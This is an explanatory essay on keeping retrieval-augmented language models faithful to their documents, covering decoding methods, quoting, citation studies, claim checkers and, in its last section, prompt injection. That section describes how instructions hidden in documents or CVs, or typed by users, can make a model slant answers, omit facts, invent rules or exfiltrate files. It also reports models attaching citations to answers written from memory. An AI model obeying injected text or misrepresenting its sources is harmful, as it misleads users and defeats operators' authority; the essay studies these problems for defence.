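Preference training leaves the old fee in the model's weights. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to keep such facts out of the weights altogether. Before training, their software looked for the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in each document and replaced them with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps its placeholder throughout one document but gets an unrelated one in the next. The model can therefore learn how a sentence about someone's birthplace works, but not who was born where. When someone asks a question, the software replaces the names in the question and passages the same way, then restores them in the answer.

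Cohen and colleagues left numbers, dates and sums of money in the text because they thought removing them would take away too much of its meaning. The software also missed 10–13% of the names, but recall still fell almost to zero. The table compares two models, each with 1.7 billion weights and trained from scratch on the same 20 billion tokens, one on ordinary text and the other on text with placeholders.

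| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, without the passage | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with the passage | 49.8% | 56.7% |
| Natural Questions, with the passage | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.1% | 48.3% |

A further test used models trained on 10 billion tokens, which could call a search tool and then had to answer from the results or abstain. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2% on Natural Questions and from 18.7% to 11.4% on TriviaQA. Even a model with almost no memory for named facts still gave unsupported answers, so such memory can't be their only source.

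Replacing names might not prevent either of the council's two errors. It would break the link between the town and its old fee of 30 pounds, but the sum would stay in the text, so the model could still learn that permits often cost about that much. The other error, "Pensioners pay half", doesn't depend on any name. It is a guess based on what councils usually do, and a knowledgeless model could learn that pattern as easily as an ordinary one.

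Reading relies on general knowledge of the same kind. A model that didn't know that "annual" means "every year", or that a pensioner is a person, couldn't make sense of the notices. The experiment therefore separates reading from remembering facts about named things, but not from general knowledge, and it's hard to see how any training method could do that. It suggests that a small model can lose nearly all of those facts and read at least as well. Removing names can also make reading harder. For example, "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" get different placeholders, so the model has to work out from the passage that they are the same person.

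All of these models were small, with at most three billion weights, and Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned them separately for each test. Nobody has shown that the results hold at the size of a commercial model. The method also requires training a model from scratch. Continuing an ordinary model's training on text with placeholders lowered its average recall only from 34.1% to 28.5%, while a model trained on such text from the beginning averaged 2.9%.

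### Subtracting the memory while the model writes

An operator who has to use an ordinary model can try to cancel out its memory at each token. Weijia Shi and others proposed a method for this in 2023, called *context-aware decoding*. The software runs the model twice at every step, once with the document in the context and once without it. Each run gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. A function called *softmax* turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Context-aware decoding combines the two sets of logits first:

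P(next token) = softmax[ (1 + a) × logits with the document − a × logits without it ]

The operator chooses the value of a. When a is zero, the formula gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the model has written "A permit costs" and only two tokens, "40" and "30", can follow.

| | Logit of "40" | Logit of "30" | Probability of "40" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the notice | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Without the notice | 0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
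| Combined, a = 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.68 |

The notice makes "40" much more likely, but still less likely than "30", the old fee. The method exaggerates the difference the notice makes. The combined score for "40" is 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.0, and for "30" it is 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.25. The two tokens become equally likely at a = 0.2, and at a = 1 the probability of "40" reaches 0.88. No value of a reduces the probability of "30" to zero. A high value also exaggerates the influence of distracting text, so if the search also returned the price of a business permit, the method would boost that figure too.

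When the passages don't mention pensioners, the formula may have no difference to exaggerate. If every token has the same logit z with and without them, the formula gives (1 + a)z − az = z, and "Pensioners pay half" is as likely as before.

Context-aware decoding can also worsen a model's tendency to answer when it should abstain. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less when given passages, and context-aware decoding would amplify that effect. Suppose the first token of "Half price" has a logit of 1.0 without the passages and 1.5 with them, while the first token of a refusal has 2.0 without them and 1.5 with them. Under ordinary decoding, the two are equally likely. With a at 0.5, their scores become 1.75 and 1.25, and the chance of a refusal drops from 0.50 to 0.38.

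The second run also adds computation for every token, and the operator needs the logits for the whole vocabulary, which closed models generally don't provide.

### Deciding case by case

A fixed value of a applies the same correction whether or not the passages and the memory disagree. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later methods that vary a. AdaCAD sets the strength of the subtraction according to how much the two conflict, and CoCoA adapts it token by token.

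Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, leave the writing alone and choose between finished answers. The model answers once from memory, giving *m*, and once with the retrieved passages P, giving *r*. The software then asks the same model how probable each answer is under different prompts. Writing ℓ for the average log probability per token and q for the question, it computes

M = ℓ(r|q) − ℓ(m|q) + 0.5 × { [ℓ(r|q,P) − ℓ(r|P)] − [ℓ(m|q,P) − ℓ(m|P)] }

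The terms before the plus sign compare how plausible the two answers are without any passages. The part in braces compares how much more plausible each answer becomes when the question is added to the passages, so that an answer isn't favoured merely because its words appear in them. The software returns *r* if M is above −1.5 and *m* otherwise.

With Llama-3.1-8B, TrustMargin reached an average F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 42.6 on two sets of complex questions, compared with 37.3 for always using memory and 36.3 for always using the passages. That gain is useful for an open quiz, but the method is wrong for the council, because whenever it picks *m*, the resident gets an answer that the model wrote without seeing any documents. It did this in 24% of the cases where the passages gave the better answer. When Xu and colleagues replaced many of the passages with random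 ones, TrustMargin used memory more often, whereas the council would want a refusal.

The formula also penalises any document that corrects an outdated memory. In the decoding example, the logits without the notice put "40" 3.0 below "30". The software would return the current fee only if the part in braces exceeded 3, which means that putting the question beside the passages would have to favour "40" over "30" by a factor of more than 20. An operator could have the software return a refusal instead of *m*, but this penalty would remain, and nobody has tested the change.

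SPARK acts inside the model, on the feed-forward networks, as ReDeEP does. It gives every layer a small gate that learns how much its network should contribute to each token:

x″ = x′ + α × FFN(x′), where α = 2σ(w·x′ + b)

Training changes only the gate's weights, w and b. α starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Values below 1 weaken the network's contribution, and values above 1, up to a maximum of 2, strengthen it. No one can label the right α for each token, so Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those that match the reference answer and the required format more likely.

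SPARK raised the average F1 score of Qwen-3-8B over six sets of questions with passages only from 75.1 to 75.9. The smaller Qwen-3-1.7B gained more, from 56.0 to 67.0, but much of that gain had little to do with faithfulness. On the three sets used to test the parts of the method separately, the small model scored 59.9 without SPARK, 65.2 with only the reward for format and 69.1 with both rewards. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the share of Qwen-3-8B's answers that exactly matched the altered passage rose from 27.2% to 28.6%. The side effects were mild. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the small model lost 1.2 points with SPARK, compared with 5.1 after fine-tuning of all its weights.

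Li and colleagues deliberately let α go above 1 because remembered facts can help when the passages are weak. The council's model should abstain in those cases. Capping α at 1 would prevent the model's memory from being strengthened, but weakening memory doesn't by itself make the model reply that the documents don't mention pensioners. The training would also have to reward refusals when the passages don't contain the answer, as Trust-Align does, and the operator would then have to check how many good answers the model withholds along with the bad ones.

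## Quoting, citing and checking answers against the source

Better prompts, further training and adjusted probabilities all leave a model free to write "Pensioners pay half". An operator can also link the output to the text of the corpus. The strictest methods show the user only copied text. Looser methods let the model write freely but require it to attach a quotation or a citation, or use a second program to check its claims before the user sees them.

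### Copying text

In *extractive* answering, a model marks the relevant parts of the retrieved passages and software displays them unchanged. Because the model doesn't write the answer, it can't alter what the source says, for example by changing 40 pounds to 30. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) describe such a service for research papers on language technology and call it hallucination-free.

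The label fits the wording, but the model can still mark the wrong text. Recski and colleagues marked the relevant text by hand in 100 pairs of a search query and a retrieved passage, then compared their choices with those of several models. Word overlap, measured by F1, was 53.6 out of 100 for the best model, a classifier with 150 million weights, and 48.7 for the best general language model. The pairs came from only 20 queries, and the researchers concede that their choices are subjective. They kept one sentence of one 4,700-character passage and three quarters of another. A question about a permit fee leaves less room for disagreement, so the council could expect a higher score.

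A model that writes token by token can also copy from the corpus if software blocks every token that would depart from it. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2022) does this in a system called SEAL. At each step, the software looks up which tokens follow the string written so far anywhere in the corpus, using an *FM-index*. This index is a compressed list of every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the places where "permit costs" begins are therefore next to each other, and the software can read off what follows. To find them, it starts from the last token of the string and works backward, narrowing the range at each step. The time this takes depends on the length of the string, not the size of the corpus.

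Suppose the council's corpus consists of two sentences, "A resident's permit costs 40 pounds a year for the first car in a household" and "A visitor's permit costs 5 pounds a day", and each word is one token.

| Copied so far | Tokens the corpus allows next |
|---|---|
| A | resident's, visitor's |
| A resident's permit costs | 40 |
| permit costs | 40, 5 |
| A resident's permit costs 40 pounds a year | for |

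The software sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, so softmax gives each one a probability of exactly zero. This masking rules out the old fee of 30 pounds, because "30" never follows "costs" in this corpus, whereas context-aware decoding could only make that fee less likely. If the corpus still contained last year's notice, the mask would allow "30".

SEAL applies the mask only to short search strings, which it uses to find passages. A separate model then writes the answer without any mask. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) interleaves masked text and free text in a single output. It also uses *beam search*, which keeps several partial strings at once and drops the least probable. This helps when the likely continuation isn't in the corpus. A model that picks one token at a time might begin with "Pensioners", which "pay half" would probably follow, and then have to continue with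 "lunch club" because the corpus offers nothing else.

Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a similar mixture for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow approved manuals to the letter. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, the software replaces the logit ℓ of each token v with

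ℓ′(v) = ℓ(v) if v continues the quotation word for word in some retrieved passage, or closes the bracket

ℓ′(v) = −∞ otherwise

After the closing bracket, the model writes freely again. The mask guarantees that any text inside the brackets appears word for word in at least one retrieved passage. Signé and colleagues found that with earlier methods that mix quotations and free text, the accuracy of quotations fell below 40% in technical fields. The mask made quotations nearly perfect with every model they tried, but reduced fluency somewhat. It doesn't affect text outside the brackets, and the model can still answer without quoting anything.

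### What exact wording leaves open

Restricting a model to copying from its documents doesn't make it abstain when they lack an answer. If a user asks about a pensioner discount that the documents never mention, a service that can only copy will display some irrelevant sentence unless its developers let it return nothing. In the test by Recski and colleagues, 53 of the 100 passages contained no relevant text, so the correct result for those was empty.

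Copying also doesn't keep a sentence whole, because the bracket rule lets the model close a quotation after any token. It could quote "A resident's permit costs 40 pounds a year" and leave out "for the first car in a household". A resident with two cars would then expect to pay 80 pounds, even though the quotation is exact. Cutting the beginning of a sentence can do more damage. If minutes record that councillors rejected a proposal that pensioners pay half, the model could quote only "pensioners pay half", which is also exact.

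An operator could require quotations to consist of whole sentences. Whole sentences can still mislead, as *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) showed for summaries made of copied sentences. It lists five kinds of problem. Two concern words such as "it" that refer to something outside the extract, two concern broken links between sentences, and the fifth covers anything else that misleads. "It costs 40 pounds a year" answers the resident's question only if the sentence before it was about residents' permits and not, say, motorcycle permits.

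*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copied snippets lose context they need in *deep research* systems, in which several models search the web, take notes and write a long report with citations. A judge model compared the snippets with the pages they came from. In one system, 3.8% of 189 snippets had lost needed context, and in another, 6.4% of 110 had. These rates are low, but the resident can't tell which quotations are affected.

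A longer extract keeps more qualifiers, but the resident has to find the answer in it. Even quoting a whole document can still mislead if the exception is in another one. For example, a disabled driver who is shown the full notice giving the fee won't learn from it that a second notice exempts them.

### Quoting by reference

Like context-aware decoding, masking requires access to the logits, which rules out most closed models. An operator can still get exact quotations from any model by having it name a passage and having a program insert the text. Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes such a method, developed for health care at the engineering firm Invetech. The software splits documents into pieces of about a paragraph and gives each a unique reference, such as "Parking notice 2026, section 2". The model is prompted to put the reference beside anything it quotes. A program then replaces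 the quoted text with the stored piece that has that reference. If there is no such piece, the program treats the quotation as invalid.

| What the resident needs | What secures it |
|---|---|
| The quoted words are in the document | Code, which inserts the stored text |
| The reference leads to a real passage | Code, which rejects unknown references |
| The passage answers the question | The model's choice of passage |
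| The sentence beside the quotation follows from it | The model's wording |
| Every claim has a quotation | The model, unless code rejects answers without one |

Willison (2024) also warned, when he described the method, that the model may pick misleading quotes or invent details in the text around them. Yeung reports a test of GPT-4 on 60 private questions. Hallucinations outside the quotations fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven answers to one. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of one question. The test suggests that the method does no harm, but it is too small to show that the method makes the rest of the answer more reliable.

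Keeping references unique is harder than it sounds. Yeung mentions corpora that hold several revisions of one document. If the council's old and new notices are both called "Parking fees", the program may insert last year's paragraph when the model took the reference from this year's notice. Putting the date in every reference would prevent that.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial version for Claude models. The software splits each document into sentences, the model writes compact pointers to them, and a program turns each pointer into the cited text and its position in the document. In another version of this documentation, Anthropic says citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers only the first two rows of the table. Anthropic also warns developers who extract data field by field that a field may come back with no value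 or no citation, and advises them to check for this in their own code.

Operators can also supply their own blocks, which the software doesn't split further. The council could put the fee and its conditions into one block, so that the model can't cite the price without "for the first car in a household". It should also put the date in the block, because the model can read a document's title but can't cite it. Sentence-level citations don't suit fees in a table. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* presents SymGen, a system that produces citations to an exact place in the source, such as a single cell.

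A service that displays only inserted text also limits what an injected instruction can do, because the model chooses the passages but doesn't write them. But most services are also meant to explain, compare or summarise, which requires the model to write text of its own.

### Citations in free text

In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to support each answer with a quotation from a web page. People rated its answers as plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the model declined to answer the third of questions it was least certain about, the rates for the remaining questions rose to 90% and 80%.

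Later systems mostly dropped the quotation and put a passage number after each sentence. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and others introduced ALCE, a test for such answers whose two measures are still in common use. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their cited passages together fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation fails if its sentence isn't fully supported. It also fails if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages are enough to support the sentence.

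Suppose the council's model writes three sentences. "A permit costs 40 pounds a year" cites the fee notice, which supports it, and a page on visitors' permits, which adds nothing. "You need proof of address" cites the page on applications, which supports it. "You can pay monthly" cites the fee notice, which doesn't mention monthly payment. Recall is 67% because two of the three sentences have support, and precision is 50% because two of the four citations provide that support. On ALCE's requests for explanations, even the best systems of 2023 left about half of their sentences without complete support.

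In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on the open web. Software opened each cited page, and a judge model checked whether the page was on the subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table gives six of the results.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
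| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A resident who clicks a link and finds a page about parking permits may stop checking there, which these figures suggest would often be too early. The scores in the last column are probably too harsh, because the scoring applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge counts uncertain cases as failures. The study describes 130 queries, but the models may have answered fewer, because the published success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which 130 queries per model couldn't produce.

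More searching made the citations worse. When the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A council service that fetches five passages once is much closer to the lower limit. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in the components of deep research systems. A component that summarised a single page in one system made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences, compared with 62% for a component in another system that summarised all the pages returned for a search. The two systems use different models, and missing citations count as mistakes, so the number of pages explains only part of the gap.

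Ordinary chat assistants with web search also leave many claims without a proper source. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled replays. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Some of the remaining claims were supported by sources cited elsewhere in the answer, or by search results that the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the search returned.

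Other tests give better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites figures from 2025 in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It notes that such scores assume the cited pages exist, whereas its own tests found that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. The council can rule out that error, because a short program can reject any citation that doesn't match a passage in the context.

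### Citations attached to remembered answers

A cited passage can support a sentence even if the model didn't use the passage to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. They use the term *post-rationalisation* for writing an answer from memory and then attaching a source that seems to agree with it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

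Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the context. The model switched its citation for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% on a set based on web pages, but for none when the four words were absent.

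Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. These agents did no better, though the comparison would probably have missed differences below about seven percentage points. The term "post-rationalisation" also implies more than the experiment shows, which is that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a source. The model may still have read the answer in the article on Ledger.

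In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested directly whether models answer from memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked again. Six open models with up to 14 billion weights repeated the original number from memory for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested. The rate depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with drug doses. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the remembered claims had a citation, about the same share as claims taken from the passages. A citation beside "30 pounds" is therefore not evidence that the figure came from the notice.

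An unfaithful citation does the resident no harm if the model's memory agrees with the notice, because she can still confirm the fee from the cited page. It harms her when the council raises the fee and the model keeps giving the old one with a link to the new notice. An operator can check for this in advance by changing a few figures in a test copy of the corpus, as Abbas and colleagues did, and seeing which answers stay the same.

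### Checking claims before delivery

A checker is a second program that reads the finished answer and the passages before the user sees anything. It splits the answer into claims and decides whether the passages support each one. If a claim fails, the service removes it, has the model rewrite the answer, or withholds the answer.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. "A resident's permit costs 40 pounds, which you can pay monthly" becomes "A resident's permit costs 40 pounds" and "You can pay monthly". A passage on business permits seems to support the second claim, because the claim no longer includes the type of permit. The software has to write out each claim in full, as in "Holders of a resident's permit can pay monthly", so that the checker compares it with the right passage. Removing a claim that fails the check can also cause errors, since the remaining claims may depend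 on it.

Liyan Tang and others published MiniCheck, a well-known checker with 770 million weights, in 2024. They had GPT-4 write documents that supported a claim only when the reader combined several sentences, and then removed a sentence to create unsupported examples. After training on such data, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of about 75% on human-labelled test sets, close to GPT-4's, at a small fraction of the cost. A later version with seven billion weights, from the company Bespoke Labs, reached about 77%.

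Older general-purpose checkers can fail badly. Abbas and colleagues gave one the claims from their experiment along with the passages they cited. Given one remembered claim and one taken from the passages, the checker told them apart 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had changed the number in every passage, so the cited passage contradicted each of the 35 remembered claims from Qwen2.5-7B, but the checker still gave those claims higher support scores on average than the others. Since the contradictions were there to detect, these data suggest that a check for support could work here. Abbas and colleagues argue that none can, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

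A plain text search for each claim's number in its cited passage would have done better. It would have caught all 35 of those claims and wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the others. The council could add such a check for fees and dates at almost no cost. The check would miss a wrong fee of £30 if the notice also mentioned a 30-day deadline, and it would flag an expiry date that the model had correctly calculated but the notice didn't state.

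### What screening achieves

Suppose the council's model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are faulty. The checker catches 80 of these but also withholds 90 of the 900 good ones. Residents then receive 810 good answers and 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share falls from 10% to 2.4% (20/830). The table compares this checker with one that catches 75% of faulty answers and withholds 25% of good ones. Those rates match MiniCheck's balanced accuracy and are still better than either FACTS judge achieved on human-labelled answers. The last row combines the first checker with a better model.

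| | Faulty answers written | Faulty answers caught | Good answers withheld | Answers delivered | Faulty share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 100 | 80 | 90 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Weaker checker | 100 | 75 | 225 | 700 | 3.6% |
| Better model, first checker | 20 | 16 | 98 | 886 | 0.5% |

In the first example, the checker withheld 170 answers, of which 80 were faulty and 90 were good. Abbas and colleagues give the rule that flagging is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the harm from a missed fault divided by the harm from a false alarm. Here 47% of flags are correct, so screening is worthwhile if a faulty answer does at least 1.125 times as much harm as a withheld good one. For most questions about fees and fines, it surely does. The same checker becomes harder to justify as the model improves. With the better model,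 only 16 of 114 flags are correct, so a faulty answer has to be about six times as harmful as a withheld good one.

Rewriting answers that fail the check gets more residents a reply, but it is risky when the documents don't contain the answer, because every attempt is then faulty unless the model abstains. Suppose the model invents a discount each time it tries to answer the pensioner question, and the checker has a 20% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that an invented discount gets through is then 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, within three attempts and 67% within five. An operator should limit the number of attempts and have the service say that it found no answer when they run out.

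### When writer and checker make the same mistake

The 20 faulty answers that get past the checker often do so for the same reason that the model wrote them. If both models learned from web pages that councils usually give pensioners a discount, both may treat "Concessions are available" as support for "Pensioners pay half".

A second checker helps only if its errors differ from the first's. If it had the same error rates but its errors were independent, it would catch 16 of the remaining 20 faults, leaving 4 among 733 delivered answers, or 0.5%. If it missed the same 20 but withheld another 81 good answers, the faulty share would rise from 2.4% to 2.7%. Using a checker from another company reduces the overlap in errors but can't remove it, because most models learn from much the same text. The search for numbers is useful partly because it fails in completely different cases from a model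 checker.

A checker's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored 5,767 answers by six older models according to how closely each sentence resembled the retrieved passages. Supported answers scored slightly higher than hallucinated ones for three Llama-2 models, as they should, but lower for GPT-4. One hallucinated GPT-4 answer, on cleaning a laptop keyboard, got a perfect score because its wording followed the passages so closely. At GPT-4's overall hallucination rate, the test set would contain only about six of its hallucinated answers, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. The cause is still plausible, because a sentence can resemble a passage without being supported by it. For example, "A permit costs 30 pounds" differs from the council's notice only in the fee. If the council changes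 its model, it has to measure the checker again on faulty answers from the new model.

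## How text in the input replaces the operator's instructions

In prompt injection, text in the input gets the model to follow someone other than the operator, which breaks the authority requirement. The injection is *direct* if a user types the text and *indirect* if the text arrives in a document. Checking an answer against its passages doesn't show whose instructions the model followed.

### Where the name comes from

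In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence into French but instead followed an instruction inside the sentence. A day later, Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) named the problem "prompt injection". Within days, Twitter users had made a GPT-3 bot about remote jobs accept blame for the Challenger space shuttle disaster and threaten people, according to Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022).

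The name "prompt injection" alludes to *SQL injection*, an attack on databases, and Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) drew the same comparison. In both attacks, software treats an outsider's data as an instruction. A website often builds a database command around text a visitor has typed, such as a surname. If the software pastes that text straight into the command, the visitor can type instructions that the database will run.

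These early attackers typed their text into the service themselves. In 2023, Greshake and others showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker doesn't need access to the service, because he can leave the text where the service will later read it. They demonstrated this on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

### Nothing in the network enforces authority

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the markers between the parts of a chat model's input began as a formatting trick. People typed "User:" before a question and "Assistant:" after it so that the model would continue with an answer instead of another question. Developers later replaced these words with special tokens that only the software inserts. They also trained models to give the operator's text priority over the user's, and the user's priority over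 text from documents.

Other parts of the training work against this ranking. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that instructions can occur anywhere in the input. A resident may paste in a letter from the council and ask the model to draft the reply it calls for. The model then has to act on a request inside a document, so ignoring every such request would make it less useful.

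Attention heads, which collect information from earlier tokens, don't keep the two kinds of text apart either. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write what a head computes as two sums:

Σ αⱼ V hⱼ (over the operator's tokens) + Σ αⱼ V hⱼ (over everyone else's tokens)

Here hⱼ is the hidden state of token j, αⱼ is the share of attention it receives, and V is a weight matrix that is the same for every token. The head outputs only the total. Training can lower αⱼ for a command inside a passage, but it can't remove the second sum, because that sum also carries the fee of 40 pounds. The model has to use the fee and ignore a command two lines below it, and it relies only on learned tendencies to do this. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore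 calls markers and written warnings useful practice but not a "hard security boundary".

Ye and colleagues measured how well models keep track of who wrote a text. They wrapped the same web pages in each of five kinds of marker, for the operator, the user, tool output, the model's reasoning and the model's answer, and trained a probe to recognise the markers from the hidden states. Because the text was identical each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside the markers for tool output, which normally surround text such as fetched web pages. In four open models, the probe still gave "user" a probability of 76–88% and "tool output" no more than 20%. These models internally represented text that sounded like a user's message as a user's message, whatever its marker.

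The probe's reading also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the injected command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command had the lowest probe readings for user text, and in 70% of those where it had the highest.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model goes further than their evidence. A probe finds one pattern that distinguishes the markers on neutral text, and the model may hold information about them elsewhere. In another of their experiments, most models followed ordinary injected commands in only 0–2% of cases. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models' memory of familiar attacks, not to recognition of the source. A new kind of attack that they designed did much better, as would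 be expected if they are right.

The operator's own text can also lose its authority. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less strongly the probe identified it as the operator's, and adding more operator markers made no difference. This suggests that the council should keep its instructions short and begin them with the rule restricting the model to the documents.

### Testing whether models separate instructions from data

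Zverev and colleagues built a test that contains no attacks. Each of its 9,160 items combines a task, a text to apply it to, and an unrelated question. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a dull product launch, and the question is what a group of crows is called. The model receives each item in two versions. It should answer the question when it is next to the operator's task, but treat it as part of the text when it is inside the text. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the output unless the model has answered the question, so software can check for an answer by searching for that word.

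separation = (items where the word appears only when the question is in the instructions) / (all items where it appears when the question is in the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the text. Its separation score is 20/80, or 25%. Its *utility* score, the share of questions it answers when they are in the instructions, is 80%. The table gives both scores for six of the nine models with no special measures, with the best of several prompts, and after preference training (DPO), which was possible only for the open models.

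| Model | Separation: plain | Separation: best prompt | Separation: trained | Utility: plain | Utility: best prompt | Utility: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | – | 83.3% | 96.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | – | 79.2% | 83.2% | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 15.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 59.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 74.0% | 51.6% |
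| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 69.2% |

The plain scores are a somewhat unfair measure because the text to be classified was in the user's part of the input, and developers train models to answer users. Telling GPT-4 which part was data and forbidding it to follow instructions there raised its score from 20.8% to 95.3%. The published scores imply that it still answered about 400 questions it should have ignored. GPT-4 also helped write the test, which may have favoured it.

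Training brought every open model above 93%, but afterwards Llama-2 answered only 16.5% of the questions when the operator asked them. If the council used a model like that, a contractor's instructions would have little effect, but the council's own might have little effect too.

In the plain setup, the weaker model in each family separated instructions from data better. Zverev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to do two things at once and so skip the extra question, while larger ones do both. They doubt that scaling up will solve the problem. A newer test, *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), uses harmless instruction-like text such as to-do notes and formatting hints. It also reports an "inverse scaling law", in which robustness falls as models grow.

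The separation score is still in use. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to the network itself, uses it as its main measure. *SecOPD* (2026) warns that searching for the answer word can overstate how often a model followed the question, because the word can occur inside a longer word or the model may quote the question without acting on it. *SecOPD* therefore uses a language model to judge the replies.

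### What injection does to a service that can only answer

The council's service has no tools. It only reads notices and writes answers, so an injected instruction can at most change what residents read.

A user can try to persuade the model to ignore its restriction. Willison (2022) quotes someone who tried a Google chat that was supposed to discuss only dogs. The model agreed to discuss something else as long as dogs got a mention. Someone who does this with the council's service gets answers from the model's weights, such as the old fee of 30 pounds. This mostly harms that person, but the council pays for the computing and may have to explain a screenshot of an answer that insults the mayor.

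An instruction in a document affects every resident whose question retrieves that document, without their knowledge. Staff who approve the document may also miss the instruction, because text that is invisible on the page can still reach the model. Suppose the firm that paints the parking bays also owns a car park. An instruction in one of its documents could make the model leave out the free bays behind the library when someone asks where to park. It could also make the model slant its answers by describing the firm's car park first and at length, or invent a rule, for example that permits are no longer valid on the high street.

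A checker that compares claims with passages deals well with only one of these, the invented rule, and it will miss even that if the firm's document also states the rule as a fact. Every sentence in the slanted answer may have support and a correct citation, and an omission leaves no claim to check. The checker also has to read the firm's document, so if it is a language model, it may follow the instruction too.

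In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a model that scores job applicants' CVs. One applicant hides an instruction in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. This can do harm even if the model has no access to anything else, because the recruiter relies on its judgement.

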